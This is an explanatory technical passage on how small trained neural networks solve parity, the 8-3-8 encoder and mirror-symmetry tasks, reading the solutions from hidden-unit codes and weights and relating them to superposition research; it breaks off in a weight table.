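When the second unit turns off, the output rises from 0 to 1, so its weight to the output unit must be negative. When the fourth unit turns off, the output falls back to 0, so its weight must be positive. The same reasoning gives the signs of the other two weights. With all four inputs on, every hidden unit is off and the output depends only on the output unit's own bias. The output is then 0, so that bias is negative.

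The hidden units' responses also determine the signs of the first-layer weights and biases. With no input on, each hidden unit's net input is just its bias, and all four units are on, so all four biases are positive. Each unit turns off at a fixed number of active inputs, regardless of which inputs they are. The fourth unit, for example, stays on with any one input and turns off with any two. Adding any second input must therefore take its net input from positive to negative, so every input has a negative weight to it. The same holds for the other three units, so all 16 first-layer weights are negative.

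The network counts the inputs that are off. As the number of active inputs rises from zero to four, the number of hidden units that are on falls one at a time from four to zero. Rumelhart and colleagues called this solution roughly a mirror image of their diagram. It has positive biases and negative weights, which training also favored in XOR. With four inputs, the number of zeros is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd, so the network can compute parity by counting either. With an odd number of inputs, exactly one of the two counts is odd, so a network that counted zeros would have to reverse the signs of its output weights and output bias.

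The sizes of the weights are harder to recover. If the hidden units reached exactly 0 and 1 and the outputs reached their targets of 0.1 and 0.9, the output bias would be −2.2 and the four output weights +4.4 and −4.4, which are the values in the diagram multiplied by 4.4. The first-layer weights are less constrained. For instance, the second unit turns off when any input is on, so each of its four weights only has to outweigh its bias, and the weights could differ a good deal.

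The hidden units printed as zeros and ones were probably close to saturation, because the 1985 tables for other tasks show intermediate activities such as 0.5 where they occurred. Some caution is still needed, since Bland gives an example of a unit that rounding mislabels. The 1985 claim that only the number of active inputs matters, and not which ones are on, can't be checked from the printed codes, because there is only one per count and not one for each of the sixteen input patterns.

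Rumelhart and colleagues had not foreseen this solution. They often found elegant solutions by giving a network more hidden units than it needed and noticing that some went unused. Analyzing the result then led them to a better solution with fewer units.

### Runs that do not count, and runs that count something else

The 1985 report presents counting as the basic pattern in its parity solutions for networks of two to eight inputs, but does not give the number of runs that fitted it. A 2026 reimplementation with published code, cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, suggests that many runs might not. It used four inputs, four hidden units and the original learning rate, but made two changes that should have made counting more likely or training easier. The hidden biases started at spread-out values that favor a different threshold for each unit, and the inputs were −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The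 main run got all 16 patterns right after 2,308 sweeps, but only two of its hidden units counted the active inputs. A third responded mainly to some of the patterns with one or three inputs on, and the fourth responded to particular patterns at every count.

The project also scored each run by how steadily its hidden activities rose or fell with the number of active inputs, with 1 meaning perfectly steady. Ten runs with different random starts scored between 0.20 and 0.90, with a median of 0.60, and the lowest score among runs that solved the task was 0.45. We can't infer from ten runs of a modified procedure how often the 1985 networks counted, but the runs show that four hidden units can compute four-input parity without all of them counting. The published explanation therefore describes one kind of solution, and a reader has to check each new network's hidden codes before applying it.

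The same runs add detail missing from the 1985 account of training. For about 1,500 sweeps, the error stayed near the value it has when the output is always 0.5, and then it fell in stages. The flat period is the early phase that Rumelhart and colleagues described when explaining why negative weights are so common, although a flat error alone does not show that the hidden units were off.

Hidden units can also count the inputs that differ from any fixed pattern. Changing one input changes this count by one, so it alternates between odd and even just as the plain count does, and the same alternating output weights work. Counting ones compares the input with 0000, and counting zeros compares it with 1111. A reference pattern such as 1100 gives negative weights from the first two inputs and positive weights from the others. Both families of XOR solutions count in this sense. The units for "first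 input alone" and "second input alone" are thresholds on the first input minus the second, which can only be −1, 0 or 1.

Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma found a solution of this type in a trained network with twelve inputs and 20 hidden units, described in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*. They trained on 1,000 of the 4,096 possible patterns and tested on new ones, a harder test than the one for parity networks in the 1985 report. They cite earlier work in which ordinary back-propagation failed this kind of test with four or more inputs. Their method added a second error signal. A self-organizing map, which is a grid of reference points, learned to represent groups of similar hidden codes, and training pulled each pattern's hidden code toward the nearest point that stood for the same answer. Nine of ten runs misclassified about 1% of new patterns, and the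 tenth did no better than chance.

To see what the network had learned, they first listed the training patterns at each point on the map. The patterns at any one point had nothing obvious in common except their parity. They then found that each input's weights to all 20 hidden units had the same sign. The weights were negative for inputs 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 and positive for the other six. Adding up the active inputs with these signs gave a checksum, which was the same for all the patterns at a given point. One group had a checksum of −2 and even parity, another −1 and odd parity, and a third 0 and even parity.

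Adding 6 to the checksum gives the mismatch count, which is the number of inputs that differ from 111000111000. Someone looking for units that count ones would have missed this, even though the computation is just as simple. The explanation uses only the signs of the weights. The researchers did not report whether the weights were nearly equal in size, so it is less complete than the explanation for four inputs. They also used the same method to train a network to name the day of the week for a given date. It performed well, but they found no comparably simple explanation of its weights.

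### How many hidden units parity needs

Rumelhart and colleagues stated without proof that a layered network with no direct connections from input to output needs at least N hidden units to compute the parity of N inputs. For the kind of network in their diagram, a short argument proves this. As the inputs turn on one at a time, from none to all N, the correct output changes at every step, so the hidden code has to change N times. If a threshold unit's input weights all have the same sign, its net input only rises or only falls, so the unit can switch only once. The network therefore needs at least N such units.

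The argument does not cover a unit with weights of both signs, which can switch several times along the same route. Fung and Li (2001) proved in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates* that N is still the minimum number of hidden units for threshold units of any kind when N is at most four. This result covers the trained network.

But the 1985 networks used logistic units, and for these the claim is false when there are three or more inputs. Li, Hirasawa and colleagues (2002) report in *Studying the Effects of Multiplication Neurons for Parity Problem* that N/2 + 1 hidden units are enough if N is even, and (N + 1)/2 if it is odd. This is easiest to understand after looking at networks with direct connections.

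Suppose each input also has a weight of +1 straight to the output unit. The output unit then receives the count, and the hidden units only have to correct it. Two hidden units are enough for four inputs. One turns on when at least two inputs are on, the other when all four are, and each has a weight of −2 to the output. With three inputs on, the output unit receives 3 − 2 = 1, and with four it receives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. The hand-designed XOR network is the two-input case. *Solving the N-bit parity problem using neural networks* (Hohil, 1999) reached the same number of hidden units, N/2, by generalizing a three-input solution. A single hidden unit can replace all of them if its activation function is a staircase that rises one step for every two active inputs.

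A logistic unit can replace the direct connections because the middle of its curve is almost straight. With a weight of 0.1 from each of four inputs and a bias of −0.2, its activity is 0.450 when no input is on and rises to 0.475, 0.500, 0.525 and 0.550 as the count increases. An output weight of 40 makes each step very close to 1, so with a suitable output bias this unit supplies the count. Two more hidden units make the corrections. The network therefore needs three hidden units for four inputs and two hidden units for three inputs, which agrees with the formula.

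This network still counts the active inputs, but a reader who expected saturated units would probably not notice, because the unit that encodes the count stays within 0.05 of 0.5 on every pattern and seems to have learned nothing. Rounding its activity to 0 or 1 would destroy the solution.

Connections between the hidden units reduce the number needed even further. With seven inputs, the first hidden unit comes on when at least four inputs are on, and it subtracts 4 from the total that every later unit receives. The second comes on when at least 2 remains, and it subtracts 2 from the total that the output unit receives. The output unit comes on if 1 is left. Together, the two hidden units and the output unit represent the count in binary, and the output unit gives the last digit, which is the parity. *Solving parity-N problems with feedforward neural networks* puts the minimum number of hidden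 units in such a chain between log₂(N + 1) − 1 and log₂(N + 1). Arslanov (2016) proved in *N-bit parity neural networks with minimum number of threshold neurons* that log₂(N + 1) threshold units are the minimum for networks ordered in this way.

Stork and Allen needed only two hidden units for any number of inputs, without direct connections, but they changed the activation function. Theirs rises steadily with a ripple on top, which is high at odd whole numbers and low at even ones. One hidden unit receives the count of active inputs and the other receives the count minus 1, so one ripple is high when the other is low. The output unit subtracts one hidden unit's output from the other's. The steady parts cancel except for a constant, the ripples reinforce each other, and the sign of what remains gives the parity. The function can be made to rise everywhere, as training by back-propagation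 usually requires.

| Network | Hidden units for 8 inputs | What the hidden units hold |
|---|---|---|
| Layered, threshold units | 8 | the count as a tally, one unit per active input |
| Layered, logistic units | 5 | the count as one graded activity, and a tally of pairs |
| Direct connections, threshold units | 4 | a tally of pairs |
| Direct connections, units in a chain | 3 | the count as a binary number |
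| Layered, rippled activation function | 2 | the parity itself, as the direction of the ripple |

The first four networks can be explained from their weights, and each explanation involves counting the active inputs. In the last network, the weights from the inputs are all equal and would work just as well for a task unrelated to parity. The designers built the distinction between odd and even into the activation function. Li and colleagues went further and used a single hidden unit that multiplies its inputs. If an active input is coded as −1 and an inactive one as 1, the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are active, so the network doesn't need to count them.

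### How long training takes

The counting solution is as easy to write down for 100 inputs as for four, but training gets harder very quickly as inputs are added. Tesauro and Janssens measured this for two to eight inputs. For N inputs they used 2N hidden units, twice the number in the counting solution, to make training less likely to get stuck. A run was complete when every output was within 0.1 of the correct answer. For each N up to six, they searched for the best learning rate, momentum (the share of the last weight change that carries over into the next) and range of starting weights. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon later ran the same networks with quickprop, a faster variant of back-propagation, and listed both sets of results in a benchmark file. The table follows his listing in *Parity*.

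| Inputs | Pattern presentations, back-propagation | Sweeps, back-propagation | Sweeps, quickprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 128 | 22.2 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 312 | 56.0 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 781 | 72.8 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 1,953 | 172.2 |

The number of presentations grows roughly as 4^N, so each added input multiplies it by about four. Each added input doubles the number of patterns, which is unavoidable when training covers every pattern, and also roughly doubles the number of sweeps. Quickprop lowers the figures without changing that trend much. Computing time grows even faster because larger networks have more weights to update.

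Running times varied over many orders of magnitude, and some runs never finished, so Tesauro and Janssens averaged the speeds of the runs and gave a stuck run a speed of zero. This method makes back-propagation look faster because, as Fahlman points out, it gives a great deal of weight to the fast runs. The figures for seven and eight inputs come from a few hundred runs each, without a search for the best settings, and are accurate only to within about 50%. The true growth rate could therefore differ from 4^N, but the growth in the table clearly appears exponential.

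Training time also depends heavily on the settings. The four-input network in the 1985 report needed 2,825 sweeps, against an average of 75 for Tesauro and Janssens. The 1985 network had half as many hidden units and a learning rate of 0.5, while Tesauro and Janssens found that a rate of 12 worked best. Their best starting weights were on a scale of about 2.5, many times larger than those in the 1986 symmetry network, and they were surprised that the best scale did not shrink as they added inputs. Raising any of the three settings made successful runs faster, but past a certain point the share of stuck runs rose quickly. They concluded that back-propagation had turned parity from an impossible task into an intractable one, and advised using it only for functions of low order.

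Spare hidden units probably account for part of the difference in speed. In *Learning by Choice of Internal Representations*, Grossman, Meir and Domany (1988) tested both sizes with a different procedure that searches for the hidden codes directly. The procedure proposes a code for every input pattern, checks whether any weights could produce the right outputs from these codes, and revises the codes if not. With 2N hidden units, it solved parity in every run for three to nine inputs. With N units, it succeeded within the time allowed in 62% of runs for three inputs, 78% for five, and only 13% for seven.

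The solution to parity is easiest to read in a network with exactly N hidden units, but training fails most often at that size. Neither group described what the hidden units in its larger networks did. The weights that Grossman and colleagues report are weak evidence that these units were less tidy than the counting recipe. Their procedure kept all weights to whole numbers, and for nine inputs the largest weight from a hidden unit to the output was 77, whereas the recipe needs only +1 and −1.

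For larger N, training on every pattern is impractical, since 32 inputs have more than four billion patterns. In an earlier study of that task, *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, Tesauro trained networks on small samples and treated the task as one that requires memorizing individual examples. The learning time at first rose as a power of the sample size, then diverged at a critical size. A network that has memorized its examples can classify them all correctly without counting the active inputs, so success on the training patterns would not be evidence for the counting explanation.

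### Parity of a few inputs among many

In a variant called sparse parity, the answer depends on only k of the N inputs, and which ones is not specified in advance. If they are known, k hidden units can count them as before, with zero weights from all the other inputs. Finding them is hard because the function has order k, so a relevant input is indistinguishable from an irrelevant one until it is examined together with all the other relevant inputs. With three relevant inputs among 30, there are 4,060 possible sets of three. Tesauro and Janssens cite analyses of related learning procedures in which training time grows exponentially with the order, possibly as fast as N^k.

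The search is slow only for methods that look for partial evidence. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, parity is a sum, so each training example gives one linear equation in N unknowns. Each unknown is 1 if the corresponding input belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. About N independent examples are enough to find the whole set by Gaussian elimination. cybertronai reports that this method solves sparse parity in microseconds.

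## The 8-3-8 encoder: three hidden units that hold a code for eight patterns

In the encoder task, every input pattern needs its own hidden code, even though there are fewer hidden units than patterns, whereas a parity network solves its task by giving many input patterns the same code. In the 8-3-8 version, eight input units feed three hidden units, which feed eight output units, with no direct connections from input to output. One input unit is on at a time, and the network must turn on the output unit in the same position and leave the other seven off.

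Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, introduced the task at Sanjaya Addanki's suggestion, as a simple model of two parts of a larger network that must communicate through a narrow channel. It was a good test because the best solution is clear in advance but hard to learn. Each hidden unit in their Boltzmann machine was either on or off, so three units had 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states, exactly enough for eight patterns. In general, N patterns need at least log₂N such units. The machine found eight different codes in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four it found seven, so two patterns shared a code and the output units could not distinguish them.

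### Reading a binary code from the weights

Rumelhart and colleagues expected back-propagation to find a binary code too. Such a code is easy to read from the weights because only one input is on at a time, so a hidden unit's net input is a single weight plus the bias. If the biases are zero and an input's weights to the three hidden units are 5, −5 and 5, its code is 101. Reading the signs of each input's weights gives all eight codes, and cybertronai's *8-3-8 backprop encoder*, a 2026 reimplementation, interprets its trained networks this way. If the bias isn't near zero, one has to add it to the weight before taking the sign.

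The output weights turn each hidden code back into its pattern. The output unit for 101 needs positive weights from the first and third hidden units and a negative weight from the second. If all three have size w and the bias is −1.5w, the unit's net input is 0.5w on its own code. Each hidden unit in the wrong state lowers this by w, so the net input is −0.5w or less on the other seven codes. With w = 4.4, the output is 0.9 on the right pattern and at most 0.1 on the rest. For any other code, the weight is positive where the code has a 1 and negative where it has a 0, and the bias is −w(number of ones − 0.5). The unit for 000 therefore has three negative weights and a positive bias. Ackley and colleagues pointed out a positive bias of this kind in their four-pattern network.

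This recipe works for any number of patterns. The weights into the output units stay at 4.4, and the largest bias grows only with the number of hidden units.

The eight codes can be assigned to the eight patterns in 8! = 40,320 ways. All of these assignments work equally well because every pair of input patterns overlaps equally. Renaming the inputs and outputs turns any assignment into any other, so these are 40,320 labelings of a single solution. The two families of XOR networks, by contrast, differed in what their hidden units computed.

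### The published codes

Rumelhart and colleagues printed the hidden codes of one trained 8-3-8 network, without its weights. The last two columns here show what happens when one rounds each 0.5 up or down:

| Active input | Hidden code | 0.5 rounded up | 0.5 rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 100 | 000 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 111 |
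| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 011 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 101 | 001 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 101 | 100 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 001 | 000 |

Only four of the eight codes are binary. Rounding the intermediate values up gives inputs 6 and 7 the same code, and rounding them down does the same to inputs 1 and 8. Rounding one hidden unit up and the other down merges either inputs 1 and 7 or inputs 6 and 8. So treating the hidden units as yes-or-no tests can't explain the outputs. The authors remarked that training often produced a fully binary code, but that in this run and many others it found a solution with intermediate values, even though the units tend toward extreme values. They didn't explain why such a code works.

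### The condition a code has to meet

Each code can be plotted as a point in a unit cube, with the three hidden activities as its coordinates. Each output unit then corresponds to a plane that divides the cube. Blair (2018), in *Geometry of Hidden Units*, teaches students to draw encoders this way, with a point for each input and a line or plane for each output. For the network to copy its input, each output unit's plane must separate one point from the other seven.

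Each output unit must come on for its own pattern's code and stay off for the other seven. It can't do this if its code is a weighted average of the others, as it would be if it lay on the line between two of them. A net input is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the unit's net input at that code would be the same weighted average of its net inputs at the other codes. Those must all be negative, so their average is too, and the unit stays off. The weighted averages of a set of points fill its convex hull, the shape made by shrink-wrapping them. Every code must therefore be a corner of the convex hull of all the codes.

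The condition is also sufficient. If a point lies outside the hull of the others, some plane separates it from them, and scaling up the weights brings the outputs arbitrarily close to 1 and 0. The input weights add no restriction, because each input has its own set and can put its code anywhere inside the cube. For example, a weight that cancels the bias gives an activity of 0.5.

A binary code works because the corners of the cube meet the condition. The published codes also meet it, although only four of them are at corners of the cube. The second hidden unit is on for inputs 2 to 5, whose codes sit at the four corners of one face. It is off for the other four inputs, whose codes sit at the midpoints of the opposite face's edges and form a smaller square, turned by 45 degrees. No corner of a square is an average of the other three, and an average that included any point from the opposite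 face would lie off the face. All eight codes are therefore corners of the hull.

Output weights for this code are fairly easy to find by hand. For example, the output unit for input 1 can have a bias of 2.2 and weights of 0, −4.4 and −8.8 from the three hidden units. The output unit for input 4 can have a bias of −8.8 and weights of 4.4, 2.2 and 4.4.

| Active input | Net input of output 1 | Net input of output 4 |
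|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | −6.6 |
| 2 | −2.2 | −6.6 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 4 | −11.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | −11.0 | −2.2 |
| 6 | −6.6 | −2.2 |
| 7 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 8 | −2.2 | −6.6 |

Each output unit gives 0.9 on its own pattern and 0.1 or less on the rest. The other six follow by symmetry. Output 1 does not depend on the first hidden unit, which has the intermediate value, and turns on when the other two hidden units are off.

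### Why training left the corners

Creak (1993), in *Notes on Elman Networks*, plotted the same table, noticed the turned square and asked why the code 000 was missing. He guessed that an output unit that has to be on when every hidden unit is off may be hard to learn, or that the turn may move the points farther apart. The first guess fits poorly with the positive biases that were common in the 1985 networks. The second is only partly right, because the turn moves the closest points on opposite faces apart, from 1 to 1.12, but moves neighbors on the turned face closer together, from 1 to 0.71. That smaller distance is why output 1 needs a weight of 8.8, compared with 4.4 for a binary code.

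The targets may be another reason the codes leave the corners. If the encoder had the usual 1985 targets of 0.1 and 0.9, an output of 0.00 where the target is 0.1 counts as an error. The error is therefore lower when each output unit gives exactly 0.1 for as many as possible of the seven patterns that should leave it off. In the binary code, each unit gives 0.1 for three of these patterns and falls below it for four. In the table above, each unit gives 0.1 for four and falls below it for only three. The squared error summed over all outputs and patterns is about 0.31 for the binary code and 0.24 for the turned one, so training could reduce the error by moving the codes off the corners. In an encoder with four patterns and two hidden units, turning the square doesn't reduce the error, because each code still has two neighbors and one opposite. Chan (1991) trained such 4-2-4 networks repeatedly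 and found a more or less binary code every time, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The turn can also be gradual. Starting from a binary code, if the four points on one face slide along its edges at the same speed, each toward the next corner, they always form a square, so the code works at every stage. The points end at the corners again, with their labels shifted by one place. The 1985 network's code matches the halfway point of such a turn. Quarter turns of the faces can put the eight corner pieces of a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube in any order, so a series of these slides can change any of the 40,320 binary assignments into any other without passing through a network that fails. The 16 kinds of XOR solution that Bland found were separate clusters with no such paths between them.

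### What rounding hides

Mitchell's (1997) textbook chapter *Artificial Neural Networks* gives the hidden activities from another run. The starting weights were between −0.1 and 0.1, the learning rate was 0.3, and training lasted 5,000 sweeps, though most of the interesting changes happened in the first 2,500.

| Active input | Hidden activities | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89, 0.04, 0.08 | 100 |
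| 2 | 0.15, 0.99, 0.99 | 011 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.27 | 010 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.71 | 111 |
| 5 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.02 | 000 |
| 6 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.88 | 001 |
| 7 | 0.80, 0.01, 0.98 | 101 |
| 8 | 0.60, 0.94, 0.01 | 110 |

Mitchell notes that rounding gives the standard binary code, and here all eight rounded codes differ. But the unrounded values resemble the 1985 table. The second hidden unit again divides the codes between two opposite faces. On the face where that unit is on, the points for inputs 2, 3, 4 and 8 have moved away from their corners in the same direction around the face, by about 10 to 34 degrees. On the opposite face, no point has moved by more than about 13 degrees. This network, too, has one face turned relative to the other, but not as far as in 1985. A reader who saw only the last column would miss this turn and take 0.60 and 0.27 for imprecise versions of 1 and 0.

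How often this happens depends on the size of the network. In Chan's 8-3-8 networks, a binary code was the most common outcome, though points shifted onto the edges in a minority of runs. In the 16-4-16 networks, almost no run gave a binary code. Chan suggested that this was because additional hidden units leave the patterns more freedom.

In 2026 cybertronai trained thirty 8-3-8 networks. All of them copied every pattern correctly, but only 21 had eight distinct codes after their hidden activities were rounded. The other nine typically had seven. The project counted these nine as unsolved and described them as local minima, because it assumed that three hidden units can hold eight patterns only if they saturate at the corners of the cube. Its own results contradict this, since the nine networks copied all eight patterns and so must have had eight distinct codes before rounding. Finding only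 seven codes was a real failure in the Boltzmann machine because its hidden units had no intermediate states. In a network of logistic units, activities of 0.55 and 0.95 round to the same bit but may still be far enough apart for the output units to distinguish.

Two features of the project limit the comparison with 1985. It minimized cross-entropy, an error measure that pushes outputs all the way to 0 and 1 rather than to values like 0.1. It also counted a copy as correct if the right output was the largest of the eight, which is a looser test than requiring that output to be above 0.5 and all the others below.

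### Two hidden units are enough for any number of patterns

If hidden units can take intermediate values, log₂N is no longer the minimum number needed. Kruglyak (1990), in *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem*, constructed a network that needs only two hidden units for any N. With two hidden units, the codes are points in a square. If they lie on a circle, they meet the hull condition, because each code is a corner of the hull and a straight line can separate it from the others. Chan found that the codes in trained 6-2-6 and 8-2-8 encoders settled roughly on a circle.

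*Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N* (Phatak et al., 1993) gave a geometric construction and proved that two hidden units are also necessary for more than two patterns. With one hidden unit, all the codes lie on a line, and the hull of points on a line has only two corners.

Using two hidden units requires more precision. If N codes are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.4 around the center of the square, each output unit's weight vector can point from the center toward that unit's code. To output 0.9 for its own code and 0.1 for the neighboring codes, the unit needs a weight vector of length 4.4/(0.4(1 − cos(360°/N))). This is about 38 for eight patterns and about 5,600 for 100, and doubling N roughly quadruples it. Minsky and Papert's worry about the growth of weights is therefore more relevant here than in the binary recipe, though growth with the square of N is much slower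 than the explosive growth they described.

The hull condition assumes that each output unit is on for exactly one pattern. If an output unit is on for several patterns, it must separate all of them from the rest, which can be impossible even when every code is a corner. Creak gave an example with four patterns and two on-off hidden units: 1100, 1010, 0111 and 0001. Each of the first three output bits is the XOR of the other two, so if the hidden units carry any two of these bits, a single output unit can't compute the third.

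The same geometry affects much larger networks that assign several labels to one input. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studies classifiers with a separate logistic output for each label and far fewer hidden features than labels. Three output units reading two features, with no biases, can produce only six of the eight possible label combinations, whatever their weights. In a classifier with 50 features and 8,921 labels for medical records, the paper identifies a combination of seven labels that occurs in the test data but that the classifier can't output for any input.

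They proved that 2k + 1 features, with suitably chosen weights, are enough to allow every combination of up to k labels. For k = 1 this gives three features. In their design, one feature acts as a constant and the weights on the other two lie on a circle, which is the same arrangement as the two-unit encoder with a bias.

### One hidden unit and a further layer

Rumelhart and colleagues also built a network in which all the input had to pass through a single hidden unit. Two input units, which together could be in any of four states, connected to this unit. It fed four more hidden units, which fed four output units, one for each state. Training took 5,226 presentations at a learning rate of 0.05, chosen because a low rate makes intermediate values easier to obtain.

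| Inputs | Single hidden unit | Four further hidden units | Output that must come on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | third |
| 11 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | fourth |
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.3 | first |
| 01 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | second |

We can work out the single unit's weights from its values. With no input on, an activity of 0.6 requires a bias of about 0.4. With both inputs on, an activity of 0.2 requires a net input of about −1.4, so the two weights must add up to about −1.8. The first input's large negative weight turns the unit off, the second input's slightly smaller positive weight turns it on, and the two weights nearly cancel when both inputs are on.

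The values 0 and 1 are the ends of a line, so an output unit could separate either one from the rest directly. The values 0.2 and 0.6 lie between them, so one threshold could not isolate either. The four further units solve this by applying thresholds at different places along the line. The third unit is on only near 0, while the second is on at both 0 and 0.2, so "second but not third" identifies 0.2. An output unit for 0.6 can have a positive bias and be turned off by either the second or the fourth unit. In the space of the four further units, every code is a corner of the hull, which the condition requires only for the last hidden layer. Chan saw the same effect in an 8-4-2-4-8 network, where the codes in the middle layer no longer formed a circle and spread over the whole square.

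The trick extends to more patterns in principle, but the authors noted that training gets harder as the activities get closer together. They suggested using a linear unit, since its activity is not limited to values between 0 and 1.

A final step that selects the largest output can replace the extra layer. In the patent *Apparatus for a Neural Network One-Out-of-N Encoder/Decoder*, Allen and Stork (1993) let input j set a single unit to the value j. Output k multiplies this value by k and subtracts k²/2, which gives jk − k²/2 = j²/2 − (j − k)²/2 and is largest when k = j. For j = 3 and four outputs, the results are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4. The third output is the highest, but several are high at once, so a threshold would fail. When the largest output is selected, the codes only have to differ from one another.

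### Superposition

In a binary 8-3-8 code, each hidden unit is on for four of the eight patterns. Researchers now use the term superposition for the general case, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network with more features than units cannot give each feature its own unit.

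Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. Their network compresses a list x of n feature values into m hidden values and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each feature's column of W gives its direction in the hidden space, and the network uses that direction both to store the feature and to read it back. In the training data, each feature is 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

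If features are active most of the time, the network stores the m most important ones at right angles to each other and does not store the rest. If they are rarely active, it stores more than m, which causes some interference between them. Without the ReLU, storing more than m features would never be worth the interference.

To see how features share the hidden space, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and computed what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at a few values, which they matched to geometric shapes:

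- 3/4: a tetrahedron, with four features in three dimensions
- 2/3: a triangle, with three features in two dimensions
- 1/2: a pair of opposite directions in one dimension
- 2/5: a pentagon, with five features in two dimensions
- 3/8: a square antiprism, with eight features in three dimensions

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees from the other. The 1985 codes have this shape, except that their two squares differ in size. The tetrahedron also appeared in early work, when Ackley and colleagues gave their machine three hidden units for only four patterns. The machine always went on to rearrange its codes until no two differed in just one bit. Four such codes lie at alternate corners of a cube and so form a regular tetrahedron.

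The resemblance between the two antiprisms probably doesn't reflect a common cause, because the networks differ in several ways:

| | 8-3-8 encoder | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Active inputs | always exactly one, with value 1 | any number, usually few, with values between 0 and 1 |
| What the output must give | which input is on | the value of every feature |
| Hidden units | logistic, between 0 and 1 | weighted sums without limits |
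| Output units | logistic | ReLU |
| Output weights | free | the same as the input weights |

The toy model's hidden values have no limits and no preferred axes, so its features behave like points spread over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compared the shapes to solutions of the Thomson problem, the problem of how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. A cube's corners form two opposite squares. On a sphere, turning one square relative to the other and adjusting the height of the shape gives a square antiprism. Its neighboring directions can be up to 74.9 degrees apart, compared with 70.5 for the cube, which reduces interference. The encoder's codes have to stay inside a cube, where the same turn shrinks one of the squares. Elhage and colleagues also warned that the shapes may be partly specific to their model.

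Having to reproduce values also limits how many features the toy model can represent accurately. When a single feature is active, ReLU removes any negative interference. But three dimensions can hold at most six directions with no positive overlap, arranged in three opposite pairs. With eight directions, some overlaps are positive, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress them, which distorts the reproduced values. The encoder only has to put each output on the right side of a threshold, so it can use biases without this problem, and two hidden units are enough for any number of patterns.

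But the encoder fails when two inputs are on. With zero biases and input weights of 5 and −5, turning on the inputs for 100 and 010 together gives hidden net inputs of 0, 0 and −10. The inputs for 000 and 110 give the same result, so the outputs can't distinguish the two pairs. Under the recipe, every output is 0.1 or below. The toy model loses information in a similar way when two features with opposite directions are active together, but this is rare if each feature is rarely active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for n independent features that are seldom active. If each of the m dimensions already holds one feature, adding another one opposite to an existing one brings a gain of order 1/n. The loss is only of order 1/n², because it occurs only when both features are active, so a solution without superposition is never the best.

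How many units a set of features needs depends on what reads them, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, sorts the theory by type of decoder for this reason. The encoder offers a small example of the same dependence:

| How the network reads the codes of eight patterns | Hidden units needed |
|---|---|
| Linear outputs that must equal 0 or 1 | 7 |
| A threshold on each output, on-off hidden units | 3 |
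| A threshold on each output, graded hidden units | 2 |
| The largest output wins, graded hidden unit | 1 |
| A further hidden layer, graded hidden unit | 1, plus the further layer |

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) draws a related distinction between linear superposition, in which a linear decoder can recover a feature almost perfectly, and non-linear superposition, in which it can't. The 8-3-8 encoder is an example of non-linear superposition. Its eight output patterns vary in seven independent directions, but three hidden units can supply only three. A linear decoder would therefore account for three sevenths of the variation in the outputs, whichever code the network had learned, and the threshold in each output unit has to account for the rest.

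## Mirror symmetry: two hidden units with balanced weights

In the mirror-symmetry task, the input is a row of on-off units. The output should be 1 if the row reads the same from both ends, like 101101, and 0 if it does not, like 111101. In a symmetric row of six units, the first three can take any values and the last three must mirror them, so 8 of the 64 possible rows are symmetric. An encoder needs a separate hidden code for every input, but here the symmetric rows can all share one code, as long as no other row produces it.

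With only two inputs, the task is the opposite of XOR, since 00 and 11 are symmetric while 01 and 10 are not. An obvious design for longer strings is therefore to solve one XOR for each mirror pair. Each pair gets two hidden units, one that detects "left on, right off" and one that detects the reverse. The output unit is on by default, and any hidden unit can turn it off. This design needs six hidden units for six inputs, and all the weights can be similar in size.

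In the 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on strings of various lengths with various numbers of hidden units, and were surprised to find that two hidden units were always enough. They called this solution much more elegant than anything they had considered before, but did not describe those alternatives.

### The two published networks

One trained network for six inputs appears in the 1985 report and another in *Nature*. Each has two hidden units, here called A and B, and no direct connections from input to output, for a total of 17 adjustable numbers per network. Both were trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The 1985 network took 1,208 sweeps and the *Nature* network 1,425.

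| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, weights to A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
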